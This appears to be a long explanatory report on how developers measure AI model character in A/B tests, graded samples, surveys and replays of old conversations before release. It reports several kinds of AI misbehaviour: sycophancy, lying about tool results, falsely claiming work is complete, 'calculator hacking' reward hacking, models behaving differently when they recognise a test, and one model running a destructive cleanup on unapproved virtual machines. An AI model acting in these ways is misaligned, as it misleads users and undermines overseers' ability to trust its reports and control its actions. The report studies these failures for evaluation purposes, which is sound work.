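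A/B tests have probably not played a major part in shaping models so far, mainly because each test provides very little information. Accepting or rejecting an update is a single yes-or-no choice, or one bit, whereas training on ratings can use millions of judgments. A/B tests also can't create new behaviors, since engineers use them only to keep or discard updates they have already made.

Small choices can add up if they are all biased in the same direction. Suppose each proposed update changes helpfulness and flattery by independent, equally variable random amounts, and users' approval rises with the sum of the two. If the developer accepts every update that raises approval, the average accepted update increases helpfulness and flattery by 0.56 standard deviations each. After 20 proposals, about ten would have passed, and flattery would have risen by more than five times the typical size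 of a single change.

This simplified example assumes that nobody checks for flattery and that users like each increase in it as much as the last, although the reaction to GPT-4o suggests that many users eventually object. A separate test that blocked any update with more flattery would stop the drift. The example mainly shows that the small amount of information in each test gives little protection if a developer runs a great many tests.

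This drift could get worse as companies run more A/B tests. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and put its founder in charge of engineering for ChatGPT and other products. But OpenAI could just as easily use the same software to count flattering replies.

### What ratings and return rates get right

Developers should still listen to their users, whose complaints seem to be more informative than their praise. Chai's results support OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down usually marks a real fault. About 84% of the ratings on Chai's app were the maximum of four stars, so a top rating was weak evidence that a reply was good. When the researchers trained a scoring model to pick replies likely to get four stars, conversations became only 1.2% longer, which could have been chance. Conversations became 9.8% longer when they trained it to avoid replies likely to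 get one or two stars.

A rise in thumbs-down ratings is a good reason to look for a fault, but a rise in thumbs-up ratings is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Some thumbs-down ratings will be misleading, since people also give them when an assistant correctly tells them they are mistaken. A developer has to read a sample of the conversations to find out which complaints point to a real fault.

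Longer experiments can correct some of the errors of short ones. Showing more advertisements on a search page raises revenue immediately, but people who see too many poor ones may learn to ignore them all. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a paper from Google, describes a way to measure this effect. Google showed different advertisements to two randomly chosen groups for weeks, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

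The researchers found that people clicked less after seeing low-quality advertisements and more after seeing good ones. They used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so Google did not have to wait months for every decision. Google also halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages, although a short test of revenue would have been evidence against the change.

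A developer could use the same design for an assistant, by giving two groups different versions for two months and then switching both to the same one. If the group that had used the more flattering version still asked for reassurance more often after the switch, the earlier version would have caused the habit. The design would also account for the effect of novelty and give people time to tire of excessive praise or abandon a tool that kept failing them.

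A longer experiment helps less when users never discover the problem. Someone who clicks on a bad advertisement finds out within seconds that it was useless, but someone whose chatbot wrongly took their side in a family quarrel may only notice that the relationship got worse, and may blame the relative. Dependence is even harder to detect this way, because dependent users keep coming back and a longer experiment will record that as success. The MIT and OpenAI trial could test for this kind of harm because participants answered questions about their loneliness and their lives offline, which visit counts would not have revealed.

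## How can a limited release measure character instead of popularity?

A developer can measure character in a limited release by grading the model's replies as well as counting how users reacted. In early A/B tests of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI took a random sample of the replies users received from gpt-5-main, the faster of its two main GPT-5 models, and measured how many were sycophantic. Sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

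Thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts cover only the replies that testers chose to rate, and they show whether testers liked those replies. To measure character, graders can judge a random sample of all replies, including unrated ones, against a written definition of the trait.

OpenAI also ran an offline evaluation with fixed messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main 0.052, where lower is better. (One sentence in OpenAI's document lists the models in the opposite order, but its table is clear.) The 64% fall is close to the live result, which suggests the improvement was not confined to OpenAI's chosen messages. OpenAI picked difficult messages, so the offline score doesn't mean that 14.5% of GPT-4o's everyday replies were sycophantic.

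OpenAI published only the relative fall in sycophancy in live use, so a 70% reduction could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. It also gave no sample size for this test and did not report how often its sycophancy grader agreed with people, though it reported 75% agreement for its grader of factual errors.

A further weakness is that OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. The model may have learned to flatter in ways that the grader doesn't detect, and the A/B test would have missed this flattery if it used the same grader. A developer can guard against this by having people, or a grader not used in training, judge the trial.

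### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how users almost immediately filled Reddit with complaints, some about broken work routines and others about losing something like a friend. By Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back and called suddenly withdrawing models people relied on a mistake. Some users had formed these attachments recently; The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* describes a composer in Paris who first tried ChatGPT in July, to identify flowers, and was soon discussing traumas from his youth with it.

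*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai concludes that losing the choice of model turned private grievances into a collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why people protested but not how many users felt the same way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) categorised about 57,400 posts. Roughly 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

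The A/B test could have measured flattery correctly and still not predicted the protest over GPT-4o's removal. To predict that, OpenAI would have had to take GPT-4o away from a random group of users and ask how they felt. An earlier survey gave it some reason to try. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes a November 2024 survey of 4,076 users in which both heavy and ordinary users seemed sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress.

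The protest is poor evidence that GPT-5 had a worse character than GPT-4o, but OpenAI did learn something useful from it. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that the complaints had shaped later models, which let users choose a friendlier style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how attached users were in August, because free users had not regained access to the model. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice this time, and people protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

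GPT-5's launch tests also left out two areas closer to character: emotional reliance, and replies to people with signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI later built tests for both. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the delusion and mania cases, while the October update reached 98% and 93%. The August scores were low partly because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Still, neither problem could be detected from GPT-5's good result for sycophancy.

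### Graders that people have checked

An automated grader is a language model that labels replies or conversations according to written instructions. It can check for any behavior the developer can define, in far more conversations than a human team could read. But its errors can distort a comparison when the behavior is rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the true rate falls by two-thirds, from 6% with the old version to 2% with the new one, the flagged rate falls by less than half, from 7.3% to 3.8%.

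Human readers can correct for this by checking some flagged and some unflagged conversations, without knowing which version wrote them. The corrected rate is

*P* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

Here *f* is the share of conversations the grader flags, *a* is the share of flagged conversations that readers confirm, and *b* is the share of unflagged ones that readers judge sycophantic. The developer should do this separately for each version, because a new model may agree with users in an unexcited way that the grader misses.

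The main drawback is the time readers need, and readers also disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies to people in distress agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two people who each labelled 70% of replies acceptable at random would agree 58% of the time.

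The same post shows how much a result depends on the comparison. OpenAI estimated from live traffic that its October update reduced bad replies by 65% to 80%, while clinicians found a reduction of 39% to 52%. The first estimate compares the update with August's GPT-5, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o on deliberately hard conversations, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the graders. Grading the same conversations both ways would show how much the graders matter.

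### Whole conversations

OpenAI graded single replies in GPT-5's A/B tests. This is enough to catch lavish praise for a bad poem, but it can miss a problem that grows over a conversation. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT's safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, among other situations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) graded 1.5 million whole conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Most of the groups of conversations that could distort beliefs escalated as the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built further claims on the answer.

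The result also depends on whether a developer samples conversations or replies. Suppose 900 conversations have 4 replies each and 100 have 40. The long ones are 10% of conversations but contain 53% of the replies, so a random sample of replies would come mostly from them. The developer should therefore state which it sampled.

It is better to have a grader read each conversation as a whole than to grade each reply and flag the conversation if any reply fails. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of replies, a harmless conversation with 40 replies has a 55% chance of being flagged. Reading whole conversations costs more, though, and exposes more of the user's private life. To save money, Sharma and colleagues first used a cheaper model to discard irrelevant conversations, but it also discarded about a tenth of the relevant ones. They also could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next,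 so they would have missed a habit spread over many short chats.

### Heavy and vulnerable users

Reporting results for heavy users separately can reveal harm that an average hides. For their 2024 study, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab each day listed the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, kept following everyone who had made the list, and compared them with a random sample of voice users. Even among the heavy users, most rarely or never had conversations with the emotional signs the researchers were looking for, but a few had these signs in more than half of their conversations.

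In an A/B test, the developer should define heavy users by how much they used the model before the trial. Otherwise, if the new version draws some contented people into using it for hours, they will count as heavy users and may make that group's average look healthier, even though the version has increased dependence.

Vulnerability is harder to establish because a grader can identify only people who reveal their distress. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, and potentially harmful exchanges were more common where those signs were stronger. Labeling users as vulnerable also creates a sensitive record, but a company can reduce that risk by keeping only the totals for each version.

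### Longer comparisons and later questions

OpenAI and MIT tracked about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months. A small number showed more and more emotional signs in their conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in people's lives had caused the change. Keeping a random group on the old version for months would help distinguish these causes, because bereavements and breakups should be about as common in that group as among users of the new version.

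The developer has to keep the old model running for one group and withhold any improvements from them. The comparison also can't reveal a harm that both versions cause equally, and it is less reliable if people use a second account or another company's chatbot. Some people may have become attached to the old version by the end, so withdrawing it could repeat the events of August 2025 on a smaller scale.

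Asking testers questions weeks later can reveal harm that no transcript contains. Sharma and colleagues describe people who sent messages Claude had drafted to partners or relatives, then came back and said the words had not felt like their own. Conversations with such signs of regret received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, but conversations in which users had adopted a false belief received more, and most of those users still held the belief.

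A survey only about regret would therefore miss many people whom the model had misled. It should also cover what respondents did after talking with the assistant, such as ending a friendship, spending money or stopping a treatment. Both groups should get the same questions, since people also do these things without a chatbot's help.

Surveys are expensive, and many participants drop out. The 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT paid $100 to each person who completed it, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits did. If the people a version harms are more likely to quit, the remaining responses will make it look safer than it is, so a developer should also compare dropout rates between versions. The researchers also thought that 28 days might be too short to show changes in well-being. They believed that users should knowingly agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so the people who answer will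 be volunteers.

### Faults that nobody listed

Graders and surveys cover only what the developer thought to ask about. Written reports can cover more if the form has testers include the reply that bothered them. These reports take time to read and overrepresent faults that annoy people. Lai's study shows one way to turn free text into counts. Two researchers coded every post independently, agreed on ten categories, and then measured how consistently they applied the categories.

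Software can also look for unexpected patterns without staff reading the conversations. Anthropic has used a tool called Clio for this when launching new features (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, describes each group, and arranges the groups for staff to browse. It discards groups with too few people or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

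The privacy rules make Clio worse at finding rare faults. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, Clio would discard a behavior that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, because it would appear only about ten times in a run of 100,000. Clio may also miss flattery if it groups conversations by topic, because the flattery will be scattered among essays, recipes and business plans. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by having a model describe the behavior in each conversation and then grouping the descriptions.

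### A plan for a four-week trial

Suppose a company with 10 million users has made its chat assistant warmer and wants to know whether the assistant has also become more sycophantic or more likely to encourage dependence. The numbers in this plan are invented, except those from the OpenAI and MIT trial.

| Group | Old version | New version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all users | 10,000 | 10,000 | Rates of each behavior in normal use |
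| Heavy users (top 5% in the month before the trial) | 10,000 | 10,000 | Rates among people with the most exposure |
| Paid volunteers | 2,500 | 2,500, half of whom can switch back | Dependence, later outcomes and reactions to losing the old version |
| Testers | None | 100 | Faults that nobody listed |

The sample of heavy users is as large as the general sample because, with a smaller one, the company would have to accept a looser limit for the people most at risk. Because the volunteers can switch back, the company can distinguish dislike of the new version from dislike of having no choice.

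For the main comparison, the company grades one conversation per person to avoid counting anyone more than once. It uses conversations from the fourth week, when the first week's curiosity has had time to fade. If someone has stopped using the assistant by then, the company grades their last conversation, so that people who left because of the new version still count.

In both samples, two readers check 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations from each version. That makes 5,200 conversations, each read twice, or about 870 hours of work at five minutes per reading.

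The company writes down its limits before the trial begins:

| Behavior | How the company measures it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Graded conversations, corrected by readers | The 95% interval must rule out a rise of 1 percentage point, in both samples |
| False claims of finished work | The assistant's claims, compared with records of what its tools did | The same |
| Discouraging users from seeing friends or getting help | A grader searches every conversation in the trial, and readers check what it flags | No statistically clear rise, and a review of every severe case within a day |
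| Hostility or threats | The same search | The same |
| Dependence | Volunteers' average score on a five-point scale | The 95% interval must rule out a rise of 0.1 points |

If the grader flags 4.5% of conversations, and readers confirm 60% of those and find sycophancy in 0.3% of the rest, the corrected rate is 3%. The margin of error on the difference between versions is then about 0.7 percentage points, so the new version passes only if its measured rate is less than about 0.3 points higher than the old one's. If the new version is no more sycophantic than the old one, it has about an 83% chance of passing in one sample and a 70% chance of passing in both. A company that finds this too strict should enlarge the samples before the trial, because it would be tempted to relax the limit afterwards, particularly if users' ratings had gone up.

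The volunteers answer questionnaires at the start, after four weeks and again two months later. If they finish at the same rate as in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, about 1,930 of the 5,000 will remain, at a cost of $193,000. The last questionnaire asks which of the assistant's suggestions they acted on, what happened, and whether they would do the same again. The heavy users stay in their groups for five more months. The company tells those on the old version well in advance when that version will end.

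Testers receive the same pay whatever they report. They should include people who will use the assistant for personal matters and in several languages. Each week they answer six questions:

1. Paste a reply in which the assistant agreed with you. What would a well-informed critic have told you?
2. What did the assistant claim to have done for you, and how did you check?
3. Which reply would you least want a friend in distress to receive?
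4. What did you ask the assistant that you would once have asked a person?
5. If the assistant disappeared tomorrow, what would you miss?
6. Did anything feel wrong in a way you can't explain? Paste the reply.

The first question can uncover flattery even when a tester is satisfied, because it doesn't ask for a complaint. Each week, two staff members sort the answers independently. If several testers describe a fault that isn't on the list, the company writes grading instructions for it and runs them on conversations from both versions. This lets the company measure how often the fault occurs in each version before the trial ends.

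## Can replaying old conversations replace a live trial?

Replaying old conversations can show how often a new model misbehaves in a single reply, without exposing any user to the model. Unlike a replay, a live trial can show how the model and its users change each other over weeks, but it requires giving the model to thousands of people before anyone knows how it will behave with them. A developer therefore has good reason to run a replay first.

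OpenAI published its version of the method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on several of the company's launches.

### The five steps

Suppose that GPT-5.2 is the current model and GPT-5.4 is about to replace it.

1. Staff draw a random sample of users' messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete everything after it.
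2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. Software audits the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add any new kinds to the list, write grading instructions for each and then freeze the instructions. An automated grader labels the replies. If it flags 20 replies out of 200,000 for a certain fault, the forecast for that fault is 10 per 100,000.
5. If the company releases GPT-5.4, staff run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

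Freezing the instructions prevents staff from changing the definition of a fault after they learn how common it was. The last step lets a developer check whether its pre-launch test was any good, which few such tests allow.

Anthropic picked hard cases for its similar test of Mythos Preview. OpenAI samples at random, so its results estimate how often a fault will occur in normal use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only OpenAI's slower reasoning models, so it left out the faster model whose flattery OpenAI measured in GPT-5's A/B tests. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine concerned honesty. Sycophancy was not on the list, and the two closest categories were encouraging harmful dependency and reinforcing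 delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the real results. OpenAI therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the launch.

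The table gives the results most relevant to character, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
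| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best forecast was for lying about tools. The model misstated what its tools had returned, or invented results, about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly.

The forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying. The predicted rate was slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. A developer that trusted the replay would have expected no problem with emotional reliance, which is the hardest fault to catch by other means.

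For a launch decision, it may be enough to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with OpenAI's usual difficult-prompt tests, which use past conversations where a model gave a bad answer. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, which is hardly better than guessing.

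The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports this result as 92% accuracy in a passage about all 20 kinds of misbehavior, but the 13 cases include none of the honesty faults. With every category included, the replays correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes. Nine of the 13 cases also came from the two earlier releases, and OpenAI made those forecasts after the releases. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. If small changes count too, the gap narrows, with the replays correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

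The forecast rates also followed the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. But any forecast will score well on this measure if it reflects the fact that some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

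Overall, the replay did not predict better than simply repeating the old rates, which takes no extra work. The replay's forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the replay about two-thirds of the time.

The replay did better where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, giving more accurate estimates than the old rates in 8 of 11 categories. This comparison favors the replay because it includes only faults for which the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows in advance which faults those will be. Still, a developer runs a test before launch mainly to learn about large changes, since the old rates are good enough when little has changed.

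The replay also gave somewhat more accurate rates than the difficult prompts in 6 of the 9 categories that both covered (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues caution against treating this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before the launch had no statistically clear advantage (p = 0.13).

### Calculator hacking

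In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The answer may well be right, so the user has little reason to complain, but the model has misrepresented how it got the answer. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn a reward without doing what its trainers intended.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on old conversations replayed with that model and found that the audit would have surfaced the fault before release. Replaying has an advantage over searching past conversations for faults, because the old conversations only needed to contain requests that would prompt calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, not examples of it.

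The finding is encouraging but limited. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new fault in ChatGPT that the researchers knew of from those releases. They also already knew there was something to find when they ran the audit. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of fault, and the researchers concluded that any such fault was unlikely to occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the audit notices every fault that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which one successful detection can't establish.

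The same fault then produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2. Chance can't explain the error, because a replay of 200,000 conversations, about the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, should contain about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, so any large gap had to come from the setup rather than from changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the setup. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. Without the setup errors, the worst forecast would have been off by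 a factor of about 2.5.

That is good news, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But a developer can run this check on a new model only after launch, when it has real conversations to compare. Before launch, it can check the setup only with the old model, so it will miss any distortion that affects only the new model's behavior.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a later replay, of GPT-5.6 Sol, contained no calculator hacking. By then the company had changed its software, and a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations typically estimated the rates of the honesty faults to within a factor of 1.5. But the GPT-5.4 replay had found only about one-twentieth of the calculator hacking that later occurred, which weakens the evidence from finding none in the GPT-5.6 Sol replay.

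Because of the changes, OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It promised to make such checks a priority. If a company revises its method with every release and never checks its old forecasts, it loses the main advantage of making them.

### Does the model know it is a replay?

A replay is useful only if the model behaves as it would with a real user. Models can often recognize a test, and some change their behavior when they do. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed ones and about 99% or more of those from standard tests. The usual signs of a test were obvious, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations it misclassified, people were informally testing the model or wanted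 help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise reason about being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for passages about how it would be graded or monitored. They found such passages in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, and more than 60% of the tests designed to detect misconduct.

The standard tests are a weak comparison, since some were math competitions and programming exercises that nobody had tried to disguise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that many of the company's own tests already use real conversations and don't have this problem. The result therefore shows that replayed chats look real to GPT-5.2, but not that they are harder to recognise than a well-made test.

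A model can behave worse when it knows it is being tested, though people usually worry about the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models heeded warnings while programming. All six heeded them less often in the test than in roughly comparable real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered. Attempts succeeded 61% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

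A recognizable test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is, so a developer can't correct the result by assuming that real behavior will be somewhat worse. Replays avoid much of this problem in ordinary chat. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that replays can still be recognizable when the model uses tools, because the developer has to imitate what the tools would have returned, and newer models are better at noticing inconsistencies.

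### Replaying work with tools

Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay. A programming assistant may edit files and run hundreds of commands, each depending on the results of the one before. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools. It gives this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

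To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a later test for GPT-5.6 Sol it was 42%, so keeping the simulations realistic takes continual work.

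GPT-5.6 Sol also provides one of the better confirmations of the method. OpenAI replayed its staff's programming sessions and forecast that the model would more often take serious, unauthorised actions that users would strongly object to. When staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive cleanup on them.

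Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a similar simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and found roughly half as many signs of serious misconduct as with Sol. Overstepping a user's instructions is arguably a matter of character, and these tests check for it in realistic conditions. But OpenAI's engineers use the model very differently from the public, and the company treats the GPT-5.6 results mainly as evidence about risks inside OpenAI.

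### WildChat as a public substitute

Outsiders can't run OpenAI's test because they don't have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats. Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical WildChat estimate would be about 24 or about 4.

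That is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking in replayed WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to its rate in deployment. An outside group could therefore have found that fault with no help from OpenAI beyond access to the model.

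WildChat is less useful for choosing between two models. Predictions based on it correctly identified which model would behave better in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also much less accurate for faults connected with tools and long tasks, which few WildChat conversations involve. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they provide little evidence about problems that develop slowly.

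Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to identify. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error for the honesty faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest loss in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty. Hiding the reasoning should make less difference to detecting flattery, because a grader can usually see it in the reply.

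The main benefit of replay for outsiders is that they can put the same questions to models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers, using 10,000 conversations and an OpenAI model as judge. For 11 of the models, their ranking was nearly identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. The agreement is reassuring, though both rankings may mostly reflect general quality. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

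A trusted tester with early access could run a WildChat replay before launch and compare the results with the developer's. This would be a useful addition to programs where testers mostly report whatever they happen to notice. But developers can also train on public conversations, so a collection that became a standard test would need to be replaced regularly.

### What only a live trial can show

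In a replay, the new model writes only one reply, at the end of a conversation between a user and an older model. This would have been a poor way to predict the hostility of Bing's chatbot, which mostly emerged in long sessions, because all the earlier replies would have come from an older and perhaps calmer model.

The same limitation affects flattery, but the direction of the error is less clear. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. If the old model gave frank advice, the replay will contain many users pushing back and may overstate how often the new model gives in. But a new model that flatters people from the start will give them less to argue about in live use, and its flattery may grow as they come to expect it.

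Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This finding probably holds for faults that depend on one request, such as helping with a crime. It is weaker evidence about faults that grow over a conversation, because the experiments were preliminary and mostly measured other things.

OpenAI partly fills this gap with tests in which a language model plays a user in distress and responds to the assistant's answers. These tests can show dependence developing gradually over one long conversation. But OpenAI makes the simulated users difficult on purpose, so the results don't show how often this would happen in real use. They also can't show whether real users would stop seeing their friends.

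OpenAI's replays also excluded business accounts, API customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. Some of these people may be more private about what they discuss, and API customers include companies that give the model a custom personality. A pilot with such a company would provide evidence that ChatGPT conversations can't. Old conversations also don't show what people will do with a feature that didn't exist at the time, or how they will try to provoke a model after its launch makes the news.

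Both methods can miss very rare faults. The rule of three applies to replays too, and OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A replay is much easier to expand than a live trial, though, because it needs only more computing power, not new users.

Replays are better than live trials at comparing two versions of a model because both versions can answer the same messages. In an A/B test, one group may happen to ask more about relationships than the other. Some errors also cancel out. A replay that finds only half of each version's faults will still correctly show that one version has twice as many as the other. OpenAI now compares new and old models this way. The method fails if the replay misses a larger share of one version's faults than the other's, as may have happened with calculator hacking.

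| Question about character | Replay | Live trial |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a reply flatter, deceive or insult the user? | Can estimate it if a grader looks for it | Can measure it, but users receive the bad replies |
| Is the new version worse than the old one? | Can compare their answers to the same messages | Can compare them in real use, usually with more noise |
| Does the model's tone get worse as its own replies build up? | Mostly misses this | Can show it if long conversations are allowed |
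| Does the model encourage dependence? | Can find replies that do, but underestimated them for GPT-5.4 | Can find these replies and follow the people who receive them |
| Do users become dependent, or regret taking its advice? | Cannot show this | Can show it if the trial lasts long enough and asks them |
| How will people react to losing the old version? | Cannot show this | Can show it if the trial takes the old version away |

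Replay could have helped OpenAI a lot in April 2025. When someone asked the flattering version of GPT-4o about selling excrement on a stick, a single reply was enough to reveal the problem. Staff could have had that version answer a few thousand old messages and graded the replies for flattery before any user saw them. But they would have had to think of grading for flattery, or run an audit that could flag it as a fault, and even the 2026 study had no category for flattery.

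The company planning the four-week trial of a warmer assistant could use a replay in the same way. If the replay showed a clear rise in flattery, the company could fix the model before giving it to anyone. If it showed no rise, the company might reasonably use a smaller random sample of users. It would still need the heavy users and the paid volunteers, because only they can show how weeks of talking to the assistant affect a person.

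## When should evidence from a limited release stop a launch?

A developer should delay a launch when the harm a warning describes, multiplied by the chance that the warning is right, is greater than the loss from waiting. Nobody knows these figures exactly, but rough estimates can help developers decide which evidence deserves weight. They also help explain OpenAI's mistake in April 2025, when it launched a GPT-4o update that users in the A/B test liked but hands-on testers felt uneasy about.

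### Testers' unease against good metrics

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far new evidence should change an estimate. Suppose 10% of a company's candidate models have a serious character fault, and that hands-on testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 candidates, they will object to 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that a candidate is faulty, given an objection, is therefore

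*P* = 60/(60 + 90) = 40%

Most of these objections are mistaken, but a fault is still four times as likely after an objection as before it. If the testers raise no objection, the chance of a fault falls to 40/(40 + 810), or 4.7%.

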